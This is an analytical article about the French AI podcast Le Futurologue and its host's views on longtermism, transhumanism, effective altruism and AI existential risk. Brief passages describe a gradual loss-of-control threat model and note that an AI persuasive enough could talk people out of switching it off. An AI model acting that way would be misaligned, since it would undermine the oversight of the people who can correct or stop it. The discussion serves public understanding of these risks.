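# Longtermism, transhumanism and existential risk on Shaïman Thürler's Le Futurologue

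## The channel and the ideas it discusses

*Le Futurologue* is a French-language podcast and YouTube channel about artificial intelligence. Shaïman Thürler, who also works as a public speaker, created and hosts it. Most episodes are long conversations with a guest, usually a researcher, writer, entrepreneur or campaigner, about how AI is affecting the media, work or private life and whether people will keep control of it. Some also cover the survival of humanity, technologies that would transform the human body and mind, and the ethics of caring about people who do not exist yet. Philosophers and activists discuss these subjects under the names existential risk, effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism.

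### The podcast and its host

The podcast was four years old in December 2025, according to its Rephonic directory entry, *Le Futurologue*, so it would have started around 2021. One of the oldest listener reviews there is by Thürler, who introduces himself as the creator and asks for ratings so that more people will find his work.

Output has sped up since. My Podcast Data's *Le Futurologue Podcast*, an entry in another directory, listed 80 episodes in June 2025, with a new one every fourteen days and an average length of 1 hour 26 minutes (about 115 hours in total). The podcast then described itself as interviews on how AI is upending the world. By late December, Rephonic listed 113 episodes, released weekly, and the description had widened to interviews, debates and analyses. The increase of 33 episodes in 29 weeks is consistent with a roughly weekly schedule. If Thürler has kept up that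 pace, the total passed 150 by the autumn of 2026.

The size of the audience is harder to judge. Rephonic lists an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 from 52 ratings, though some reviewers complain of one-sidedness. It also shows the podcast at number 38 among technology podcasts on Apple's French chart, 108 in Belgium and 186 in Switzerland. Fifty-two ratings are too few to support firm conclusions, and these figures leave out YouTube viewers. Thürler funds the work through donations and a web-hosting sponsor, and he appears on other people's podcasts as a guest and debater.

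He also records alone. In one solo episode he answers questions from his audience. The topics in the chapter list reproduced by My Podcast Data include whether he will keep making videos for his main channel, which is separate from the podcast, whether he feels so much pressure to make each video better than the last that he can't start the next one, and the cost of the studio where he now records.

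The interviews follow a set plan. Thürler introduces the guest in about a minute, then works through about ten subjects, many of them put as blunt questions, such as whether we should be kind to machines or ban bots that imitate the dead. My Podcast Data has chapter lists for seven interviews, and all seven include "Un message à l'humanité" (a message to humanity). It comes last in six of them. In the seventh, with an AI safety researcher on the board of the French organisation EffiSciences, it takes just under three and a half minutes and is followed by open-source AI and other questions. Thürler invites guests to give this message whatever the topic of the interview. One of the seven had come to talk about deepfakes and another about the future of the web.

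The evidence for the episodes is their titles, descriptions and chapter lists, without recordings or transcripts. A chapter heading shows that a subject came up and roughly for how long, but not what anyone said.

Thürler's own opinions are easier to establish because he has put some of them in writing. He wrote the essay *Transhumanism and AI* (2025) for the website of the French Transhumanist Association, then posted it on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss their work. He treats extinction through AI as a serious possibility and calls designing AI that shares our values the greatest challenge in human history. He also rejects the idea that people who work on AI safety dislike technology, comparing them to civil engineers, whom nobody calls "anti-bridge" for making sure that bridges stay up.

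### Four ideas that often travel together

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This includes a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived its arrival. A war that killed half of humanity would be worse than anything in recorded history, but it wouldn't qualify if the survivors could rebuild. The term became widely used because of a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thürler's essay describes as foundational. Thürler also borrows Bostrom's example of a "Disneyland without children", a future full of technological marvels run by machines that feel nothing, where intelligence survives but everything that made survival worthwhile is gone.

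Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with limited resources, often by comparing what charities achieve per dollar. Its concerns extend beyond the far future. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a post on the movement's forum, refers to global health and animal welfare as its "classic" causes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The post argues that the movement should take on a new mission, making the transition to a society with AGI go well, and should add the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of human power to its causes.

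Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities of our time. Some philosophers defend a stronger version, which holds that effects on the far future outweigh everything else in our most important decisions. Many objections to longtermism are really objections to the stronger version.

Transhumanism is the view that technology should be used to extend human lifespan and abilities beyond their present biological limits. The EA Forum's definition includes radically longer life, greater wellbeing and higher intelligence. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology is less friendly, describing a movement that treats technology as the only way past human limits and connecting its growing influence with the rise of Silicon Valley. Thürler writes most sympathetically about the technoprogressives, transhumanists who want enhancement to be available to everyone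 but not compulsory.

A person can hold any of these ideas without the others. Someone who gives a tenth of their income to buy malaria nets, but doubts that anyone can influence what happens in the year 3000, is an effective altruist but not a longtermist. Someone who hopes to live to 200 may have no opinion about later generations. Others may want humanity to last a million years with its present bodies, or care about distant descendants out of religious duty without ever comparing two charities. Existential risk is slightly different because it is a class of possible events rather than a doctrine. A parent who fears that AI will kill their children in 2035 takes existential risk seriously without needing a theory of the far future.

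Thürler's essay supplies evidence for this independence, at least between transhumanism and worry about extinction. He sorts transhumanist opinion on AI into five camps:

- AI carries little or no existential risk and great benefits. Ben Goertzel, who heads the transhumanist association Humanity+, is the example.
- The risk is high and worth taking. Thürler puts Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, here.
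- Machines replacing humans would be a natural succession. Thürler attributes this to Google's co-founder Larry Page.
- Technology should advance as fast as possible, as the "effective accelerationists" and the investor Marc Andreessen hold.
- Advanced AI should slow down or stop. Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky stand for this camp, and both have long transhumanist histories.

The sorting is rough. Not everyone on the list would accept the label "transhumanist", and Thürler's figure for Amodei, a 25 percent chance of extinction within five years, is too specific. In a 2023 interview Amodei spoke of a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. That includes many outcomes other than extinction, and he set no five-year limit. Still, people who agree about enhancing humans can disagree about almost everything to do with AI.

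Critics reply that treating the ideas one by one misses how they work in practice. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism looks forward to a boundless expansion of life, singularitarianism to the arrival of superhuman AI, cosmism to the settlement of space, and rationalism to better habits of reasoning. In the working paper *Effective Altruism: Doing Transhumanism Better*, Gleiberman (2023) draws a closer link, arguing that effective altruism serves as a vehicle for the older transhumanist movement.

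Thürler concedes part of this. He says that transhumanists started the field of AI safety, and explains that anyone with grand hopes for the species has a reason to ask what might end it. But he objects to grouping so many people under one label. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI development halted, and Andreessen, who wants it faster, so it seems to him a way to criticise everyone at once without answering any single argument. Sirius, an insider, also asks whether many people really accept the whole set of beliefs in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an October 2023 interview with Torres. The critics' claims about shared origins, personnel and money are well founded, but they don't settle whether the arguments are any good, and the longtermist argument in particular can be judged separately.

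### The longtermist argument

Longtermism has three premises, the first of which is that future people matter morally. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a simple case for this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): if someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later, the delay does not make the cut less bad.

The next claim is that people alive today may be a very small fraction of all who will ever live. About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, another trillion people would be born in under 8,000 years, and mammal species often last about a million years.

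The third premise is that present choices can change how things go for those people. These choices might determine whether those people exist at all, or what kind of world they live in, for instance if a regime or a set of values became impossible to dislodge. Together, the three premises suggest that a moral person should care a great deal about improving the long-term future.

An illustrative calculation shows how much work the numbers do. The figures are invented. Suppose that a trillion future lives depend on humanity surviving this century, and that some project would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Then the expected number of lives saved is

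1,000,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,000,000.

"Expected" here means an average weighted by probability. In 99,999 cases out of 100,000 the project makes no difference, and in the remaining one it saves all trillion lives. If the project cost a billion dollars, it would save lives at $100 each, while the best global health charities need several thousand dollars per life. People who already compare charities this way understandably found the argument compelling.

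Its critics first question the 1 in 100,000 figure. Nobody has observed a hundred thousand civilisations, so the figure can't be based on an observed frequency. If the true figure were 1 in 100 billion, the same project would save ten lives in expectation, at $100 million each, and no available evidence could distinguish between the two figures. The project might even increase the risk, since work meant to make AI safer might teach companies how to build it sooner.

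Longtermists answer that anyone who refuses to estimate a risk and ignores it has in effect set its value at zero. Some risks also have decent estimates. Astronomers, for example, can count large asteroids and work out how often one hits the Earth. And the case for prevention may not need the trillion at all, since a reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the chance that all eight billion people now alive will die saves 80,000 of them in expectation. That last reply seems right, but it weakens the case for longtermism, because if the living are reason enough to prevent extinction, the argument no longer depends on the far future.

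The trillion figure has its own problems, which the philosopher David Thorstad has emphasized. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent in this century and in every later one, humanity can expect to survive nine more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would be a huge achievement, but it would raise the average only to ten, because the later risks would remain. The extra century amounts to some 13 billion births at the present rate. To get the enormous numbers back, longtermists have to argue that the present is unusually dangerous and that risk will fall to a very low level if we get through it. Many of them do believe this, but it is a substantial prediction that is left implicit in the simple calculation.

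Another objection, which would hold even if the probabilities were known perfectly, is that people who never exist do not lose anything. If humanity died out, the eight billion people who died would be victims, but there would be no trillion others for whom things had gone badly. The philosopher Jan Narveson described the underlying idea as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, the trillion people who would never be born do not count when weighing the harm of extinction.

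The usual longtermist answer is again Parfit's. Large policies change who meets whom and when people conceive, so after a few generations they change which individuals exist. Suppose we use up the world's resources and leave our descendants in misery. Those same people would never have existed had we acted otherwise, so none of them can complain that we made them worse off. If an act is wrong only when it makes someone worse off, we have done them no wrong, which hardly anyone can accept.

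Longtermists also point out that most people think it bad to create a child certain to live in agony, although that child too would otherwise not have existed. They argue that if possible misery counts, possible happiness should too. Some philosophers reply that the two are different. That difference is one of the roots of suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. Thürler devotes a chapter of one of his solo episodes to these views. Someone who accepts the difference can leave the trillion lives out of the calculation and still have a longtermist concern, because if humanity does survive, it matters greatly whether later generations live under a tyranny they cannot end.

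## Earlier interviews on transhumanism and effective altruism

In "Polarisation, Complotisme et Bitcoin" (polarisation, conspiracy theories and Bitcoin), an earlier interview on *Le Futurologue*, Thürler discussed both transhumanism and effective altruism with Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who runs the YouTube channel Science4All. Laurent Alexandre, probably the best-known French advocate of enhancing human intelligence, also seems to have been a guest, but the evidence is two listener reviews. Other interviews may well have covered these subjects, since the podcast's directory entries list chapters for only a small part of its back catalogue.

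### Half an hour on effective altruism

Hoang works on AI security. According to the biography reproduced by My Podcast Data, he wrote his thesis in Montreal, did postdoctoral research at MIT and sits on the data and AI ethics committee of the telecoms company Orange. He also co-founded Tournesol, an association that wants the public to have a say in what recommendation algorithms promote. Science4All had 240,000 subscribers at the time.

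The directory prints episode descriptions and chapter lists separately, but in the same order. In both sequences the Hoang interview falls between one with the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron and one about the future of the web. The chapter list in that position has headings on polarisation and on blockchain, which fit the title, so the match is hardly in doubt. The surviving part of the list starts more than eleven minutes in:

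| Chapter | Starts at | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 11:36 | 2 min 5 s |
| Effective altruism | 13:41 | 28 min 56 s |
| Polarisation | 42:37 | 9 min 32 s |
| Scepticism | 52:09 | 9 min 42 s |
| Big Tech lobbying | 1:01:51 | 6 min 6 s |
| The superiority of YouTubers | 1:07:57 | 5 min 18 s |
| Blockchain, crypto and NFTs | 1:13:15 | 9 min 4 s |
| A message for humanity | 1:22:19 | |

Effective altruism takes up about a third of the interview, three times as much as polarisation, the first topic in the title. That share is lower if a heading is missing between 13:41 and 42:37. The interview spends two minutes on transhumanism, enough for a definition and a brief opinion.

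The Hoang interview came out by June 2025, when the directory already listed it, and probably no earlier than November 2023. It is three places below an interview about deepfakes that has a chapter on the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI, and so must have come out after the newspaper sued on 27 December 2023. If the directory runs from newest to oldest, as most do, and Thürler was releasing an episode every fortnight, the Hoang interview came out about six weeks before the deepfakes one. It is therefore early compared with the weekly output of late 2025, but it probably doesn't belong to the podcast's first two years.

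By November 2023 effective altruism had become a much more awkward subject than when the podcast began. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been one of the movement's largest donors and its most famous example of "earning to give", taking a highly paid job to donate the income. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He would have been an obvious topic for an interview with chapters on both effective altruism and cryptocurrency, although no heading mentions him.

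The headings also don't show whether Hoang defended the movement or attacked it. His published work is a better guide to how he chooses problems. In *Le Fabuleux Chantier* (2019), he and the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that making AI "robustly beneficial" is urgent and requires people from many fields besides computing. Two years later, with Louis Faucon, they published *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health*. These algorithms determine much of what billions of people watch, so slightly improving the health information they promote could reach more people than almost any conventional campaign.

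Effective altruists would recognise that reasoning, since they commonly rank problems by how much harm is at stake, how few people are working on them and how much difference extra work would make. As a problem, recommendation algorithms rank high on the first two criteria. The third is harder to meet, because the companies that own the algorithms profit from keeping people watching and have little reason to let outsiders change them.

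Tournesol is Hoang's attempt to get around this problem. Contributors compare two videos at a time and judge which one should be recommended more widely, and the platform turns thousands of these comparisons into scores. In the 2021 paper that introduced the project, Hoang and his colleagues argued that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, because anyone who can flood the data with fake judgments can steer the result. Tournesol therefore limits how much a single account can move a score.

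These works concentrate on systems that already exist. A longtermist could accept everything in them and still think Hoang has picked the wrong target, since people can later repair the damage from a misleading video about vaccines but can't reverse extinction. One could reasonably reply that societies that can't agree on basic facts will struggle to regulate dangerous technology, so better recommendations today might also lower the risk of a catastrophe later. But that reply relies on a long causal chain, with as little measurement behind it as most longtermist estimates. Hoang's case for working on recommendation algorithms doesn't need it, because the present harms are large enough. None of the three works is about longtermism as such, so it would be a mistake to read them as a verdict on it.

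In a separate interview on recommendation algorithms, Thürler also asked Hoang why he focuses on them and how they compare with a future "super AI".

Among the other interviews in this part of the directory, the one with Tisseron comes closest to life extension. Two of its chapters, nearly seventeen minutes in all, cover "deathbots", programs that imitate a dead person, usually from the messages and recordings they left. One chapter is about whether to ban deathbots and "lovebots", and the other is about the beliefs deathbots will encourage. A deathbot doesn't extend the dead person's life, because that person experiences nothing, however convincing the family finds the imitation. Transhumanists who hope to upload their minds have to explain why an upload would be different, and a perfect imitation of someone's conversation wouldn't show that it is.

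### Laurent Alexandre and the race against machines

European Scientist's *A conversation with Laurent Alexandre* introduces Alexandre as a urological surgeon, essayist and entrepreneur with an interest in transhumanism. He founded Doctissimo, a popular French health website. The two reviews that mention him as a guest, both on the podcast's Rephonic page, are hostile to the podcast. One complains that the host and almost all the guests are against AI, but makes an exception for Alexandre. The other gives him as an example of a bad guest who had come to sell his books.

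Both reviews were about a year old in December 2025, so the interview probably came out by the end of 2024. Neither reviewer gives the interview's title. The first reviewer's complaint implies that Alexandre spoke about AI, and more favourably than the other guests. It is unknown whether he and Thürler also discussed enhancing humans.

AI and transhumanism are closely connected in Alexandre's work. In *La Guerre des intelligences* (2017), he argued that ordinary schooling would not keep people competitive with AI, and that parents would turn to embryo selection and brain implants to make their children more intelligent. He also linked the two subjects in a *Le Figaro* debate with Jean-Marie Le Méné, president of the Fondation Lejeune. In Gènéthique's summary of the debate, *Transhumanism*, Alexandre calls the triumph of AI "unavoidable" and says that it "pushes towards eugenics and neuro-technology".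 Le Méné replies that no software can imitate the complexity of the human soul, and that the real danger is the commercialisation of life.

Alexandre now forecasts very steep growth in AI. At a dinner debate in January 2025, he predicted that within a decade human intelligence would be worth a thousandth of what advanced AI could do. The podcast description *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence* reports this and also cites a gain of one IQ point every 4.5 days, which is about 81 points a year, or 811 in ten years. IQ can't measure such a gain because it places people relative to other people. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so an extra 811 points would put a machine 54 standard deviations above the average human, where there is nobody to compare it with.

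If the figures were meaningful, they would count against enhancement as a way of keeping up with AI. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that choosing the most promising of ten embryos might add 11 to 12 IQ points, and later estimates are lower. At the rate in the podcast description, AI would gain that many points in under two months, while the child would take about twenty years to grow up.

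Thürler makes much the same objection in *Transhumanism and AI*, where he names Alexandre as a supporter of enhancing people for the job market. He writes that people can't win a competition with AI, because it doesn't sleep or take breaks, thinks fifty times faster than they do and can copy itself instantly. He also thinks they shouldn't try to compete. He compares the situation to the arrival of tractors, when nobody fitted people with giant wheels so that they could keep up. Society reorganised itself instead, and people no longer had to spend fourteen hours a day in the fields. He would likewise welcome the end of work.

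The tractor is a weaker precedent than Thürler suggests. Farm workers who lost their jobs could move to factories and offices because tractors couldn't do that work, whereas Thürler assumes that AI will leave people no other work to move to. Their livelihoods would then depend on who owns the machines and whether the owners share the proceeds. Thürler did raise this problem in his podcast interview about the campaign group Pause IA, which has a chapter on the dangers of a universal basic income. His argument against Alexandre's remedy still holds, because a few extra IQ points wouldn't help people in that position either.

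Thürler also rejects Elon Musk's proposal to merge people with AI through brain implants, which Musk's company Neuralink is developing. He argues that AI will probably overtake us before many people have implants, and that a hostile AI might be able to hack the implants.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants to make some people intelligent enough to work out how to control AI. He has suggested editing the genes of adults, although he admits that it is unlikely to work. Thürler again replies that there isn't time. That is right if AI development continues at its present speed, but Yudkowsky also wants to halt it, and a long enough halt would provide the time. Thürler's objection is therefore much stronger against Alexandre, who regards the triumph of AI as unavoidable, than against Yudkowsky.

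### The French dispute over transhumanism

Many French transhumanists would not want Alexandre as their spokesman. Marc Roux, a leading figure in the French Transhumanist Association, has spent years arguing for a left-wing transhumanism. Roux has no confirmed appearance on *Le Futurologue*, but he is relevant because Thürler's essay for the association borrows its vocabulary.

In a talk in January 2017, Roux traced this current to the American sociologist James Hughes and his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He cited internal surveys of the international transhumanist organisation, which then had about 2,000 members. More than 40 percent identified with technoprogressivism and around 20 percent with its libertarian rival. Roux added that most French-speaking transhumanists came to see themselves as technoprogressives in the years that followed. He is hardly a neutral source, and a membership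 survey leaves out the investors and company founders who have most shaped the movement's reputation. But the figures are evidence against the common assumption that transhumanists are overwhelmingly libertarian.

Hughes first called his position "democratic transhumanism". In an interview published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Roux and Hughes discuss what it requires. Hughes lists strong civil liberties, protection for minorities, a fairly equal distribution of wealth and power, and a strong state, a list that would suit most social democrats. In a short autobiographical text, Roux mentions that he has also put the case to French institutions, speaking at the National Assembly and giving evidence to the national ethics council. He and Didier Coeurnelle wrote *Technoprog* (2016), which presents transhumanism as serving social progress.

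The argument for this position starts from ordinary medicine. Vaccines give healthy people a resistance they were not born with, and contraception changes how a healthy body works, yet few people reject either for not being a cure. The technoprogressives see no good reason to refuse a safe treatment that could add twenty healthy years to life just because it does more than restore health. A ban would mostly stop people who couldn't afford to travel for treatment, while an unregulated market would give the rich another advantage to pass on to their children. The technoprogressives conclude that public health systems should offer such treatments to everyone without forcing anyone to take them.

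The promise that nobody will be compelled is the weak point. A drug that improved concentration would be legally voluntary, but if most candidates for a competitive examination took it, those who refused would be at a disadvantage. Equal access makes this worse, since more people would take the drug. Thürler objects to the plans of Alexandre and Musk because they would leave the unenhanced behind, but free and universal enhancement could also leave behind those who refuse it, wherever people compete for a fixed number of places. Longer life and better health are easier to defend, because one person's extra years don't reduce the value of anyone else's.

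Other French critics reject the whole project. *Transhumanisme*, an article in CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of France's national research organisation, is subtitled "from illusion to imposture" and describes Alexandre as one of the movement's zealous apostles. Illusion and imposture are separate charges, because someone can honestly hold a mistaken belief about what technology can do, whereas an imposture requires someone to pass off a hope as a forecast, usually with something to gain from it.

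The charge of illusion is strong against the boldest promises, since nobody knows how to copy a human mind into a computer and no treatment has been shown to extend human life much beyond its present maximum. The charge doesn't refute Roux, who argues that if such treatments arrive, everyone should have them. But it should affect how much attention that possibility gets. A government that spent years planning fair access to immortality, while poorer citizens died several years earlier than richer ones from ordinary diseases, would have its priorities wrong even by technoprogressive standards.

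Some critics worry instead that transhumanists may succeed. In *Vers la déconstruction du transhumanisme*, Herbrechter (2025) calls deconstructing transhumanism the most urgent political programme there is, perhaps more urgent than dealing with climate change, because the planet may not last long enough for the climate crisis to have its full effect. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the movement is selling fantasies. The two views are partly compatible, because false promises can still attract billions in investment and distract governments from more useful work. But the harm then comes from wasted money and concentrated power, and showing that it is more urgent than climate change would take far more evidence than the failure of some technological promises.

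Thürler's position overlaps with that of some critics of transhumanism on the place of work. *Le transhumanisme au service de l'idéologie du travail* (2023), an article in the Quebec journal *Politique et Sociétés*, presents transhumanism as a new instrument of capitalist exploitation. Thürler, writing for transhumanists, criticizes Alexandre's version for an "ultra-capitalist logic" that treats work as an absolute necessity. He draws a narrower conclusion than the article, rejecting enhancement as a way of competing for jobs but keeping the freedom to choose it for other reasons.

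## Existential risk, suffering and AI in the later episodes

Thürler comes closest to setting out his own views on the podcast in a solo episode, where he answers audience questions and then discusses six subjects on which he has changed his mind. The episode was out by June 2025. If the directory lists episodes from newest to oldest, this one followed the EffiSciences, Pause IA and Hoang interviews discussed below, so it dates from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

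### Bets and changes of mind

One listener asks Thürler for his "pari bayésien" (Bayesian bet) on when AGI will arrive and what might happen then. Thürler takes six and a half minutes to answer. The chapter list contains only the question, so his forecast is unknown.

A Bayesian bet is a probability that someone revises as evidence comes in. Suppose a person gives AGI by 2030 a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. They then see a result that they think was three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. Their odds become 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. Thürler gave his own forecast of this kind at least eighteen months ago, and AI has advanced so much since then that he would have had to revise it several times.

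The listener's question also combines two estimates. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035, and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe once it has arrived, the combined chance is 10 percent. People often quote one of these figures as if it were the other, or blur what counts as a catastrophe, as Thürler did with Amodei's estimate in his essay.

The episode spends another six minutes on the best ways to reduce the risks from AI. After some questions about how he works, it covers changes of opinion on suffering-focused ethics, meditation, Stoicism, the banality of evil (Hannah Arendt's phrase for how ordinary people do terrible things without hatred), osteopathy and free will. Suffering-focused ethics comes first and gets the most time, almost three minutes.

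It is unclear whether Thürler moved towards suffering-focused ethics or away from it. The rest of the list doesn't help much, because the six changes of mind may well go in both directions. People who change their minds about these subjects have usually stopped believing in osteopathy but taken up meditation.

In his 2025 essay, Thürler presents Bostrom's "Disneyland without children", a future run by machines that feel nothing, as something to fear. For someone who cared only about suffering, that future would be close to ideal once it had arrived, because nobody in it could suffer. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that Thürler probably didn't hold the most extreme version of the view when he wrote the essay. He could still have held a moderate one.

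### What happens when suffering counts for more

The moderate versions start from the common intuition that relieving suffering is more urgent than adding to happiness. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a person in pain makes a direct moral appeal for help, whereas nobody who is already doing well has a comparable claim to be made happier. Most people would agree that a doctor with one free hour should treat a patient in agony before cheering up a contented one, but they disagree about how far to extend this priority.

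An illustrative example, which is not Thürler's, shows why the answer matters for existential risk. Imagine a future that contains 100 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering. If both count equally, its value is

100 − 10 = +90.

If suffering counts twenty times as much, its value is

100 − (20 × 10) = −100.

An empty world has a value of zero, so losing this future would be a great loss on the first calculation and an improvement on the second, where suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this future and still disagree about whether it should happen.

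No instrument measures suffering, so the obvious way to define a unit of it is by the trades people would accept, such as a day of severe pain for a certain number of good weeks. But units defined this way already reflect people's own priorities, so anyone who then multiplies suffering by twenty is claiming that people are badly wrong about their own lives. Defenders of suffering-focused ethics do sometimes claim this, pointing out that people agree to such trades while they are comfortable and often want to take them back once the pain starts.

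The philosopher R. N. Smart turned the second calculation into an objection in 1958. If only suffering matters, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it. Smart took this as a refutation, and most philosophers have agreed with him.

But very few people with suffering-focused views want extinction. Some of their reasons are practical. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would kill billions of people slowly, and any survivors would live in a poorer and more violent world. If no one survived, wild animals would still die of hunger, disease and predation for hundreds of millions of years, with nobody left who might one day help them. And if AI killed us, it might then create new minds that suffer.

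These are good reasons to oppose any extinction that could plausibly happen, but they don't answer Smart, who stipulated a painless and complete one. In reply to him, many defenders say that killing people against their will is wrong whatever the totals come to, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. Others stress that they could be mistaken about ethics, and that a movement working against human survival would make enemies of everyone it needs to persuade. Simon Knutsson, in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019), replies that traditional utilitarians have the same problem, since their theory would require killing everyone if happier beings could replace them. He is right, but that leaves both theories with the problem. The rule against killing is the strongest of these answers, but anyone who relies on it has accepted that reducing suffering isn't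 the only thing that matters.

The same people often want to reduce s-risks, the risks of futures with vast amounts of suffering. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argued for doing so in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). Such a future might involve a permanent tyranny, or software minds that can feel pain and companies copy by the billion because copies are cheap.

This work doesn't require anyone to give suffering extra weight. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance of the future in the example and a 1 percent chance of one with no happiness and 10,000 units of suffering. Even if both count equally, the expected value is

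(0.99 × 90) − (0.01 × 10,000) = −10.9.

Removing that 1 percent would do more good than any other option here. The figures are invented, and the 1 percent is no better supported by observation than the probabilities in the longtermist argument. Nobody knows whether software can suffer. Thürler has come near the question at least once, in a conversation of almost eleven minutes with Serge Tisseron about whether we should be kind to machines, though it may have been about what cruelty does to the people who practise it.

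AI also raises a concern beyond how to weigh extinction. An attempt to give a machine good values can go particularly badly wrong, because a machine trained on what people value can be pushed precisely towards the opposite. In a small example from 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write text that people liked when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. The model still wrote fluent English, but it learned to produce what the raters had marked lowest, which was sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished.

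### The risk from automation

The EffiSciences interview has the chapter headings that deal most directly with existential risk. Thürler's guest was a former telecoms and software engineer who had become an AI safety researcher, sat on the EffiSciences board and had co-founded the European Network for AI Safety. He was probably Jonathan Claybrough, judging by this biography. FOSDEM's *Jonathan Claybrough* (2024), a speaker page for a software conference in Brussels, describes him as a software engineer who moved into AI safety and works with both organisations. *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, a fundraising post on the EA Forum, lists him as an EffiSciences board member who helps to oversee the network. Claybrough's FOSDEM talk was about reducing the risks of open-source AI, which is also the subject of the interview's last chapter.

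European researchers and organisers set up the network, ENAIS, in 2023 because they thought AI safety groups in the region had too little contact with one another.

About forty minutes of the interview are on the existential risk of automation ("le risque existentiel de l'automatisation") and what to do about it. The first ten are on the risk itself, and the rest cover the difficulties of reducing it, the solutions, alignment versus governance, whether one can be optimistic about putting the solutions into practice, and the means they would need.

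"Automation" could refer to AI that automates AI research and so improves faster than anyone can follow, or to a slower process that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). A company lets AI handle its purchasing because the AI is cheaper and better at it, and competitors have to do the same. Banks, courts and armies follow, each for sensible reasons, and eventually people no longer understand the systems well enough to correct them. Governments that once depended on workers for taxes and soldiers have less reason to listen to them. If people permanently lose control in this way, it counts as an existential catastrophe, even without a war against the machines.

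People could in principle stop at any point, but a company that stopped would lose customers to one that hadn't, and a country that stopped would worry about its neighbours. The slow version is therefore mainly a coordination problem.

It also affects the choice between alignment and governance, which is discussed for four and a half minutes. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. Governance covers the laws, treaties and company rules that decide who may build such systems and under what conditions. If every company had a perfectly aligned AI, competition would continue, perhaps faster, and people could still lose control of the economy as a whole. Governance alone can delay a dangerous system, but the system will still be dangerous when the delay ends if nobody knows how to make it safe.

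After the message to humanity, Thürler and his guest spend another five and a half minutes on whether AIs will align themselves. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the standard reply to some people's hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might still pursue something worthless. Even if there are moral truths and the machine discovers them, it would also have to care about acting on them. A person can, for example, understand why a con is wrong and use that understanding to become a better con artist.

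### Whether to pause, and what to fix first

The interview on Pause IA, a French group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, has the most political chapter list. The surviving description again doesn't name Thürler's guest. Maxime Fournes, who co-founded the group, is an obvious candidate but is unconfirmed. On another podcast, which the consultancy delaware introduces in its *AI*, Fournes warned that AI could be as devastating as the atomic bomb and discussed cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control.

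Thürler spends less than four minutes on whether a pause is feasible. Supporters have a better answer than people expect, because training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and inspectors can count chips. But programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips. A limit that caught every dangerous system this year might miss some in three years, so the inspectors would have to keep lowering it.

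The longest surviving chapter, at seven and a half minutes, is about AIs being more persuasive than humans. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, had already found evidence for this by having people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few personal details about its opponents, such as their age and politics, the odds that they moved towards its position were about 80 percent higher than for people who debated a human. Without those details, the advantage was too small to be sure of. The debates were short, and GPT-4 is now very old and far less capable than newer models. Persuasion matters to existential risk because an AI that can talk people out of switching it off doesn't need force to stop them.

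Another chapter is about whether a point of no return is near. Others cover cybercrime, universal basic income and the power of the big technology companies. Most of these are serious problems but not existential ones. Cybercrime could cost the world trillions, but people would still recover. Dependence on a basic income might be harder to reverse.

Hoang's other interview begins with recommendation algorithms, which most listeners already use. Its early chapters cover the algorithms' dark side, whether they could do good, and "fake news vs mute news". Mute news is Hoang's term for important information that hardly anyone hears because something more entertaining crowds it out. Waag's *Science4All*, a short guide to his videos, summarises his main point that these algorithms maximise engagement instead of truth or wellbeing because somebody chose that goal, and that the resulting harm is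 predictable.

Described this way, a recommendation algorithm is already a small alignment problem. The company wants satisfied users but has the algorithm maximize a measurable substitute, such as watch time. Anger keeps people watching, so the algorithm promotes content that provokes it. Hoang can therefore argue that society has failed at an easy version of the alignment problem and has little justification for attempting a harder one. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years will answer that the easy version can wait. Thürler spends about fifteen minutes on this disagreement, covering super AI versus recommendation algorithms, when human-level AI might arrive and the reasons for Hoang's focus.

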